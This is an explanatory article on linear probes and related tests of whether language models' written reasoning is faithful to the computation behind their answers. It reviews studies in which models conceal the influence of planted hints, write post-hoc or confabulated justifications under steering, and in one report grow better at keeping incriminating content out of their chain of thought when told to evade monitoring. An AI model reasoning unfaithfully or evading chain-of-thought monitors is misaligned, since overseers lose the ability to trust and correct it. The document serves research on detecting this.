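# Linear probes for testing whether a language model's written reasoning matches its answer

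## Written reasoning, hidden states and the meaning of faithfulness

Linear probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information it contains. One of their newer uses is on large language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning sometimes describes how the model reached its answer, but a model can also reach an answer another way and then write steps that lead to it. Readers often cannot tell from the text alone which happened. A probe provides evidence from inside the model to compare with the text.

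### How a model turns text into more text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a next token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all current models are transformers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the design as a vector that grows by addition. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, and a stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer adds twice: an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, with learned weights that decide how much to take from where, and a feed-forward block transforms what has collected at that one position. For layer $\ell$ at a given token:

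$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at that layer and token position (many papers call it the residual stream activation). After the last layer, $L$, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ that has one row per vocabulary token. That gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this step as

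$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

where LN is the rescaling. Only the last hidden state has to work as a prediction. Nothing in this arrangement forces the vectors in the middle of the stack into a form that people can read, hence the need for probes and similar tools.

While a model computes a token, information moves up through the layers and forward along the text. It can return from a late layer to an early one only through a written token, which re-enters at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text at some point. Some newer designs loosen this constraint, including looped transformers, which send a hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of looped transformers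 in its GPT-6 Astra model alarmed safety experts, who mainly feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps.

A chain of thought is the reasoning steps a model writes before its final answer. It began as a prompting technique, and developers now use reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" to produce long chains. In the basic form of this training, as Korbak and colleagues describe it, the reward depends only on the final answer. The training therefore favours steps that help the model get the answer right, whether or not they accurately report how it got there. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two reasons a model might reason in writing. It may need the text as working memory for a hard task, or it may just tend to write steps even when the task is easier. In the second case, the steps are less constrained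 to match the model's computation.

Developers read these chains to catch misbehaviour, so their reliability matters in practice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better able to control what the chain contains. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the company takes the trend seriously and stresses that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

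### Faithful, plausible, correct

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. The usual reference for the term is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes it from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human raters should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matches the model's process would not need the explanation. They also reject using reference answers written by people, since these record how a person thinks the problem should be solved. They recommend grading faithfulness by degree, because every explanation is an approximation that loses something, and so every method would eventually fail a yes-or-no standard.

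*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that faithfulness is also separate from correctness, since a chain of reasoning may reflect what the model relied on and still be wrong. For example, if a model miscalculates, writes down the error and bases its answer on it, its written reasoning is faithful.

The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose a prompt asks what twelve pens cost if four pens cost £3, and accidentally includes a leftover answer key with "£9" in it. The model writes that twelve pens make three packs of four, that three packs at £3 each come to £9, and that the answer is £9. Every step is correct, and so is the answer. Now suppose the model copied £9 from the key and would have given that answer whatever steps it wrote. This is post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning written after the answer has in effect been fixed.

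Even a careful reading of those two lines of arithmetic would not reveal it. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) states formally that an observer cannot tell from a consistent chain alone whether it is step-by-step reasoning or an explanation after the fact. Telling them apart requires changing something and observing the effect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference in terms of the route information takes. In faithful reasoning, information travels from the prompt into the chain and from the chain into the answer. In the pen example, it bypasses the chain and goes directly from the prompt to the answer.

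### Planting a hint

The earliest widely cited test for that shortcut came from Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They put biasing features into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed authority, or worked examples whose right answers follow a pattern. The models' answers followed the bias, and their chains of thought gave other reasons. In 2025 Chen and colleagues measured this in reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their headline finding that, when a hint had influenced its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

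Young then ran the design on 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of the six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that option; another hid a fake answer key in the question's metadata. A hint counted as influential if the model's answer moved to the hinted option, and the score was

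$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 influenced answers, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a false reminder of their own earlier answer in only 35.5%.

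This is not good evidence of a large improvement since 2025. Young reports a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues reported 39% for nominally the same model. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends on the scoring method. On identical transcripts, a language model acting as judge gave 69.7%, while a second procedure that began with keyword matching gave 82.6%. Part of that difference probably comes from the keyword stage, which accepted any mention of the hint, while the judge's instructions required that the reasoning depend on it. The design also has a weakness, because a model that wavers between two options can choose the hinted one by chance, and the formula then counts it as failing to acknowledge a hint it never used.

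### Cutting and corrupting the chain

The other family of tests alters the reasoning instead of the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer immediately, producing what later work calls a forced answer. If the forced answer already matches the final one after a sentence or two, the remaining sentences did not change the answer. The chain changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions.

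In a second test, they had another model write a mistake into one sentence, let the assistant continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as in the first test. Paraphrasing the chain barely affected accuracy, so the wording was probably not carrying a hidden code. Replacing the chain with rows of dots gave no benefit over having no chain, so the extra computing time alone did not explain the gains. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answer more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the 175-billion-parameter one.

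These earlier results come from models that predate reasoning training, but researchers still use the tests. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) applied the simplest one to four much newer models on 100 grade-school maths problems, asking for the answer with reasoning and then for the number alone. With one chain per problem, reasoning changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude and Gemini therefore gave the same number without written steps about three times in four. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem, Claude's figure rose from 27% to 89%. Sampling more chains should leave the average per chain roughly unchanged, so the increase looks more like a measurement problem than a fact about Claude.

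Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, went back to corruption with a much larger sample. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small and by now old open model from Google, the error carried through to a wrong answer as follows:

| Task set | Accuracy before tampering | Error carried through |
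|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The rows are not fully comparable because only the maths problems got numerical errors. Jia and Mu therefore tested numerical errors on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard, where 64.5% carried through. How hard a problem is for the model seems to matter far more than the type of error. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between needing to write out reasoning and tending to do so. It also agrees with Lanham and colleagues, who found that models relied less on the chain of thought as they grew larger and as addition problems got easier. In general, fewer errors carried through in a DeepSeek model with reasoning training.

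### What the behavioural tests leave open

In the pen problem without the answer key, a capable model could work out three packs at £3 within its layers before writing anything, then write down that same calculation. Its answer would survive cutting the chain, and may well survive corrupting a step. Both tests would count against the chain, even though the written steps describe what the model did. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning can be post-hoc and still be faithful. A chain can also pass these tests without being faithful. If the answer changes when the text changes, the model is using the text, but not necessarily with the meaning a human reader would take from it.

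An answer that survives an altered step is ambiguous in another way. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have read it, noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu tried to separate silent recoveries from open corrections, and found that the split varied widely with the wording of the judge's instructions, while the number of wrong answers stayed the same. They claim only that their method measures how tightly the text constrains the answer, and they treat whether the text reflects the internal computation as a separate question.

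Hint tests can detect only whether a model fails to mention the influence that the experimenter planted, so they miss any influence that nobody thought of. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also observes that most of these methods evaluate a model or a whole response and show little about what any particular step contributed. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge the underlying difficulty, which is that they could not know whether the chain was faithful to the model's internal reasoning without a separate way to understand that reasoning.

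### Three questions to keep apart

Hidden states are the obvious place to look for evidence separate from the written reasoning. A linear probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries, with weights fitted on labeled examples. A vocabulary lens turns a hidden state into scores over the model's own tokens. The logit lens, for example, applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Gemma-2-9B produces a hidden state of 3,584 numbers for each token at each of its 42 layers. Both methods need the hidden states themselves, which outsiders can get only from open-weight models.

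Reading something out of a hidden state can support three quite different claims, and much of the confusion in this field comes from sliding between them:

1. Is the information decodable? That is, can a stated method read it from the hidden state with better than baseline accuracy?
2. Does it match the text? The decoded answer or step may agree with what the model has written so far, or contradict it, or be present long before the text gets there.
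3. Does it drive the answer? A hidden state can hold information that the rest of the computation never uses, so this takes an intervention: change the information and see whether the answer changes.

In the pen example with the answer key, a probe might find "£9" in the hidden states before the first step. This would show that the answer can be decoded before any written step produces it, but not that the model's final answer came from that early "£9". A probe that detected only the presence of the key in the prompt would give the same result.

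What a probe can reveal also depends on the label its designer chose. An answer probe predicts the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a similar target, decoding how far the answer had formed at each step of the chain. A step probe predicts the content of an intermediate step, such as the "three packs", or whether the model relies on that step. Other probes predict whether the model relies on a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work in which probes applied after the chain predicted hint use better than a language model that read the whole chain. Finally, a probe can predict whether the answer will be correct, which is different from predicting the answer itself. If the model's answer is fixed at an incorrect £12 from the first token, a correctness probe can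 predict the error without containing any information about the £12.

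## Training a probe to read the answer before the reasoning starts

The most direct way to look for post-hoc reasoning is to train an answer probe on the last token of the prompt. The model has then processed the whole question but written nothing, so whatever the probe finds cannot have come from the chain of thought. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with one of the simplest possible probes, so their experiment is a good introduction to the method.

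### Fitting the probe

Cox and colleagues used prompts that each contained four worked examples, a yes/no question and the opening words "Let's think step by step:". They recorded the hidden state at the final colon, at every layer, and then let the model write its reasoning and answer. They used that answer as the label for the hidden state, whether or not it was correct. Because the prompts offered "yes" and "no" as options (A) and (B) in random order, the label had to be the meaning of the chosen option rather than its letter.

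They used 500 questions per task to fit the probe and another 500 to test it. To fit it at layer $\ell$, take the average of the training hidden states that led to "yes", take the average of those that led to "no", and subtract:

$$\mu_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{i \in D_c} h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad w^{(\ell)} = \mu_{\text{yes}}^{(\ell)} - \mu_{\text{no}}^{(\ell)}$$

Here $D_c$ is the set of training questions that the model answered with $c$, and $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at the colon for question $i$. The vector $w^{(\ell)}$ is a difference-of-means direction, and it is the entire probe. A test question then gets a score equal to the cosine of the angle between its hidden state and that direction:

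$$s_j^{(\ell)} = \frac{h_j^{(\ell)} \cdot w^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_j^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert w^{(\ell)} \rVert}$$

The AUC is the share of yes/no pairs in the test set that these scores put in the right order (ties count half):

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{yes}}\, n_{\text{no}}} \sum_{i \in \text{yes}} \sum_{j \in \text{no}} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Suppose hidden states had two entries instead of thousands. Two training questions that the model answered "yes" have hidden states (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two that it answered "no" have (0, 2) and (2, 4), with mean (1, 3). The direction is therefore $w = (3, -1)$, and four test questions score as follows:

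| Hidden state | Model's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | yes | 0.84 |
| (2, 3) | yes | 0.26 |
| (2, 2) | no | 0.45 |
| (1, 4) | no | −0.08 |

Pairing each "yes" question with each "no" question gives four pairs. Three are in the right order, and the exception is a "yes" at 0.26 and a "no" at 0.45, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC depends only on the ordering and needs no cutoff, so it doesn't matter that one "no" question has a positive score. For the same reason, an AUC of 0.9 doesn't mean the probe would guess 90% of answers correctly.

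The main alternative is logistic regression, which models the probability of a "yes" directly:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the training labels. Logistic regression can therefore find signals that a difference of means misses. For example, one entry of the hidden state might separate the two answers but be noisy, while another contains only the same noise. Logistic regression can learn to use the second entry to subtract the noise from the first. A difference of means gives the second entry a weight of about zero, since its average is the same for both answers.

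Fitting a flat boundary carries a greater risk of overfitting than taking a difference of means, which has much less freedom to fit noise. With only 500 training points in thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points perfectly, even if the labels are random. High accuracy on the training questions is therefore not evidence that the probe works, so researchers usually penalise large weights and always test on new questions. Training a probe on shuffled labels gives a further check.

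The experimenter also has to choose which layer to probe. Cox and colleagues report the layer with the highest AUC for each model and task. They calculated those AUCs on the test questions, so picking the best of a few dozen layers probably inflates the published figures slightly.

### Results on four yes/no tasks

The five models are fairly old and small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Two are from Google's Gemma 2 family and three are from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All are instruction-tuned: their developers trained them to follow requests but not specifically to reason at length. One task asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone. Social Chemistry asks whether an action is socially acceptable, and Sports Understanding asks whether a sentence about a named athlete is plausible. Logical Deduction gives the relative positions of three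 objects and asks whether a statement about their order is true.

These are the AUCs of the best probe in each case:

| Model | Anachronisms | Social Chemistry | Sports | Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
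| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

On two of the tasks, then, the answer is almost perfectly decodable before the model has written a word of reasoning.

The probe must be detecting something about how the model represents the sentence, including when the model is wrong, and not just the truth, such as whether the sentence really contains an anachronism. The evidence comes from the smallest Qwen model, which gets only 67.2% of the Anachronisms questions right with written reasoning. On a balanced test set, a probe that detected only the truth would predict this model's answers with an AUC between about 0.67 and 0.80, depending on how the errors split between false positives and false negatives. The actual AUC is 0.988.

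Cox and colleagues attribute the lower figures on Logical Deduction to the task's need for written reasoning. If the model works out the order of the objects in the chain, there is no answer to find at the colon. Reasoning does help Gemma 2 9B on this task, raising its accuracy from 65.4% without a chain to 89.6% with one. Under this explanation its AUC on Logical Deduction should be the lowest, but it is the highest. Gemma 2 2B has the lowest AUC, although its accuracy is almost the same without a chain (62.4%) as with one (62.2%). Averaged over the five models, reasoning also helps about as much on Sports (9.4 percentage points) as on Logical Deduction (9.7), yet the Sports probes do far better.

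I would guess that two different things lower the AUC here.

One is computation that happens in the chain of thought. The other is inconsistency. A model that scores 62% on a yes/no task is close to guessing, and because the sampling was partly random, no probe could predict those guesses in advance.

### Steering along the probe's direction

To test whether the model uses the decoded answer, Cox and colleagues turned the probe into an intervention. They took questions that the model had answered correctly and, at every token it generated, added a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state at the best layer:

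$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They always pushed towards the wrong answer, increasing the strength in steps up to 20.

A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model's output and thereby change its answers. They therefore repeated the experiment with random directions $r$ orthogonal to the probe's direction $w$ and of the same length, so that $r \cdot w = 0$ and $\lVert r \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$. In the two-dimensional example, where $w = (3, -1)$, one such direction is $(1, 3)$.

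Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing along random directions for every model and task. Random pushes still flipped many answers, with the flip rate levelling off at around 50%, as one would expect from a model guessing between two options. The gap was widest for the two largest models, mostly because random pushes affected them less. An earlier abstract of the same work, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, gave a flip rate of over 50%; the current abstract replaces that figure with "often".

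GPT-5-mini then classified the reasoning in the flipped cases. Two patterns matter most for faithfulness. In confabulation, the model states a false premise that supports the wrong answer. For instance, a steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence about him seem plausible. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

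Many flipped cases were simply incoherent, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow even from those. In a random sample of 200 that Cox and colleagues used to check the judge's consistency, the judge put 108 in this category, 47 under confabulation and 40 under non-entailment. (It called the other five sound, which should be impossible for a wrong answer.)

The first rival explanation they consider is that steering just breaks the model's reasoning. They reply that random pushes of equal size have less effect, and that a broken model could not pick false premises that fit the answer so well. This reply works for the confabulated cases. But over half of the sample is incoherent, and incoherence increases with the strength of the push, so breakdown probably accounts for a fair share of the flips.

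Another possibility is that steering alters some belief, the altered belief changes the reasoning, and the reasoning produces the answer. The answer would then still follow from the written reasoning, but the reasoning would start from a corrupted belief. Against this, they point to non-entailment, where the reasoning stays correct and the answer flips anyway. They concede, however, that steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have favoured "yes" or "no" directly at that token. Stopping the steering before the final phrase would help to test this, but they leave that to future work. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model's answer normally comes from what the probe found at the colon.

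They also tried GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and steering had little more effect than the random directions on any task. They guess that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the chain. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues found more mixed results on analytical and commonsense questions. Reasoning models often used the chain post-hoc, as instruction-tuned models did, while models distilled from reasoning models (trained to imitate their output) relied on it heavily.

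### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering reasoning models. They studied how models decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather lookup, or reply without one. Their main models were Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and their benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, mix requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they can't. They trained logistic regression probes to predict the model's own choice, starting just before the first reasoning token.

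At that point the probe's AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. It dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, though the two may still have differed in nearly 20% of cases.

For steering, they computed a difference-of-means direction from the hidden states before the reasoning, then added or subtracted it while the model read the prompt and generated its reply. These are the shares of 100 held-out decisions that flipped at the strongest setting, with reasoning switched on:

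| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the overall range as 7 to 79%. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction of similar norm for a different yes/no distinction, true versus false statements in a logic dataset, and it flipped nothing. This control is a useful addition to random orthogonal directions because it shows that a meaningful but irrelevant direction has no such effect.

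The steered reasoning often rationalized the new decision. When a user asked to hear "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it justified setting the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of this model's induced calls on When2Call, and 53 of those relied on invented facts, settings or user intentions.

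Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because they thought mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components, needed a different steering technique. The weak effect that Cox and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B may therefore be due to their method as much as to its being a reasoning model.

The high AUCs before the reasoning are less surprising given that the prompt usually makes clear whether a suitable tool exists. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools at all. On BFCL, a probe could also do well partly by recognising which subset a request comes from, because the requests with unsuitable tools come from one subset and the straightforward ones from another.

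### Arithmetic that the model works out as it writes

The picture changes when the question requires several dependent steps. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, used small made-up problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model's chain then works through B = 5 and A = 1 + 5 to reach A = 6. All values are single digits, so their probe has ten possible outputs instead of two:

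$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{d \in \{0,\dots,9\}} (W h + b)_d$$

They trained a separate probe for each combination of token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 problems that shared no equations with the training set. Each probe predicts the correct value rather than the model's own answer, but the two nearly always match because the models solved nearly all the problems. They counted a value as computed at the first token where a probe at any layer exceeded 90% accuracy.

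For problems of this form, the best probe on Qwen2.5-7B before the chain predicted A correctly 17.9% of the time and B 50.5% of the time. During the chain, both figures rose to at least 97%. Across nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, accuracy on A before the chain never exceeded 26%. In five of them it was 17.8%, which looks like the score for always guessing the most common digit. When a problem stated a value directly, such as B = 2, and no calculation was needed, the probes read it with 100% accuracy before the chain began.

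The 50% accuracy for B is well below the 90% threshold but well above guessing, so these models seem to have done part of the one-step sum while reading the problem. An earlier version of the study, by Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), reported that models resolve single-step values before the reasoning starts, so the conclusion evidently depends on where the threshold is set.

Kudo and colleagues used activation patching to find out which hidden states the answer depended on. They ran the model on a second problem and copied the hidden states from that run into the first, one equation and four layers at a time, to check whether the output changed to match the second problem. Patching the written steps often changed the final answer, while patching the problem statement had little effect. The step "B = 5" likewise depended on the "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written and hardly at all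 on the identical equation in the question, although some models outside the Qwen family showed a weak link to the question.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the chain is faithful to the answer in this setting. They kept the written text fixed while patching, so the experiment cannot show whether something in the prompt had already determined what the chain would say. They exclude that question from their scope. They also see no real conflict with the work on yes/no tasks, since most of those questions need only factual or commonsense knowledge, and the probes did worst on the task that requires deduction. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* found a similar difference between tasks. Steering towards an answer choice made models invent supporting reasoning, but post-hoc reasoning was less common in step-by-step maths.

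### Predictable is not the same as decided

The hidden state at the end of the prompt depends only on the prompt. A probe that predicts the answer from this state shows that the answer follows closely from the prompt, as it does for any easy question.

In the example of the soldier with the iPhone, a model could rely entirely on its chain. It would write that the battle took place in 1945 and that the iPhone came out in 2007, then draw its conclusion from those two lines. Its hidden state before the chain would probably still reflect the clash between the two eras, because the model has just read about both. A probe could learn to detect the clash and predict the answer almost perfectly, even though the model had not yet settled on one.

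When Cox and colleagues converted their probe directions into scores over the vocabulary, the top tokens included "impossible" for Anachronisms and "unacceptable" for Social Chemistry. They conclude that the probes detect general concepts that determine the answer, and they think it reasonable to call such a concept a pre-committed answer. That label seems too strong, because a model can initially represent something as impossible and still reach a different answer after reasoning.

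The researchers also altered the written reasoning and found that an answer can be predictable before the reasoning starts and still depend on it. They first replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses per model and task. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of answers changed, which supports the idea that these models often don't need the reasoning. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its Sports answers, despite a probe AUC of 0.956. They also replaced the reasoning with a slightly edited version that implied the opposite answer. On Anachronisms, where the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model, this flipped between 52% and 78% of answers.

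A weak probe result also doesn't prove that the model needed its chain. Removing the chain changed none of the 50 Logical Deduction answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, although the probe's AUC was only 0.69. The model could evidently produce those answers without written steps, perhaps by computing them only when it had to respond.

Simple baselines can show how much of a probe's success comes from obvious features of the question. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's code would pass its tests, but prompt length alone gave 0.657. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a baseline using four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, beat every hidden-state probe on transfer to new data. The probes in both studies predict correctness rather than the answer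 itself, so an answer probe needs its own baseline, such as a classifier given only the question's text.

Another approach is to remove the cues. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses a task in which every candidate answer appears once, in the same role and in a random place. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems when it wrote out its reasoning. Before the reasoning started, the probe identified the answer 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% expected by chance.

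Even if a model really does lean toward one answer early on, it may end up giving another. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states, to read the state just before the recommendation. Jo tested six runs that ended with "drive", and in five of them the oracle still output "walk". It gave that answer only 17% of the time on unrelated text. Either the model changed its leaning very late or the oracle was wrong, and six runs are too few to tell which.

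It also helps to check how strongly the model leans toward an answer before reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) sorted 302 forecasting questions by how widely the model spread its probability over possible answers before reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy only in the middle of the range. When the model already strongly favoured one answer, there was little left to gain, and when its probability was spread most widely, reasoning could not supply the missing facts. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) adds that the answer a probe decodes may not be the one the model would output at that point. Forcing the model to answer before it reasons would check this directly.

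The clearest test would compare runs of the same question, because then neither difficulty nor topic can explain a difference in outcome. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this for correctness, using hidden states from the first 16 to 128 generated tokens. Across different questions, simple features predicted success about as well as the hidden states did, but the hidden states still carried some signal about which of two responses to the same question was correct. An answer probe at the end of the prompt cannot pass this test, because two runs of the same prompt have exactly the same hidden state until the model starts to write.

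## Following the answer through the written reasoning

Two runs of the same prompt diverge once the model starts writing, and an answer probe can track each run. Researchers let the model finish its response, split the reasoning into sentences or paragraphs, and record the hidden states at the end of each piece. They label every piece with the model's final answer, train a probe to predict that label from the hidden states, and plot its accuracy against the fraction of the reasoning written so far.

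The test questions must not appear in the probe's training data. Pieces of one chain share a topic as well as a label, so a probe trained on some of them could match the others by topic and output the same label. The right-hand end of the curve also deserves little weight, because most chains state their answer before they finish, and from then on the probe can detect it from the written text.

An accuracy curve averaged over many questions can look very different from the curve for any single chain. Suppose that a probe reads ten chains, each answering a four-option question, and that in each chain its accuracy jumps from chance (25%) to 100% at a single step. If that step falls in the first tenth of the first chain, the second tenth of the second, and so on, the average climbs steadily and passes 62.5% at the midpoint, even though each answer becomes decodable all at once.

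An answer can also appear and then disappear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore distinguishes whether the model would give the correct answer if made to answer at a given point from whether its answer stays correct at every later point. A test of faithfulness can make the same distinction using the model's final answer instead of the correct one. For example, suppose a model is made to answer at five points in its reasoning and gives £12, £9, £12, £9 and £9, and its final answer is £9. That answer is available at the second point but stable only from the fourth.

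### Probe, forced answer and text monitor

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of reasoning. The main models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Every question had four answer options.

To get the forced answer, they cut off the reasoning after a given paragraph, inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of a formatted answer, and recorded the probabilities of the four letters. The monitor was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only the question, the options and the reasoning so far. They told it to infer which option the model was leaning toward without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

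The probe was an attention probe, which pools the hidden states of all the tokens so far at one layer. In its simplest form, with $T$ tokens written, it computes

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot h_t)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} \exp(q \cdot h_s)}, \qquad c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t h_t, \qquad P(\text{answer}) = \text{softmax}(Wc + b)$$

where training sets $q$, $W$ and $b$. The vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and the rest is an ordinary linear classifier applied to the weighted average $c$.

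Suppose a chain has three tokens with hidden states (0, −2), (3, 1) and (0, −1). The first entry is large at tokens where the model has just weighed up the options. The sign of the second entry gives the model's leaning at those tokens, but is noise at the others. With $q = (1, 0)$, the three tokens get weights of about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05, and the second entry of the weighted average is 0.77, which correctly indicates the positive answer. A linear probe on the last token would give −1, and one on the plain average of all three would give −0.67.

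The attention probe takes more input than a linear probe, and it is also nonlinear. If the weights $a_t$ were fixed, the output scores would still be weighted sums of hidden-state entries. But the weights depend on the hidden states, so the probe can give more weight to the positions in the text whose hidden states indicate the answer.

On exam questions answered by DeepSeek-R1, the best attention probe predicted the final answer with 88.0% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the chain. The best linear probe, which took one token at a time as input, reached 31.9%. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model's current answer isn't readable at every token.

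That may be so, but they tuned the training settings on attention probes and reused them for the linear one. These settings matter a great deal, since a low learning rate reduced even the attention probe to 25.5%. They also used one linear probe for every position. The linear probes of Cox and colleagues, trained for a single position just before the reasoning, did far better, though on easier two-way questions.

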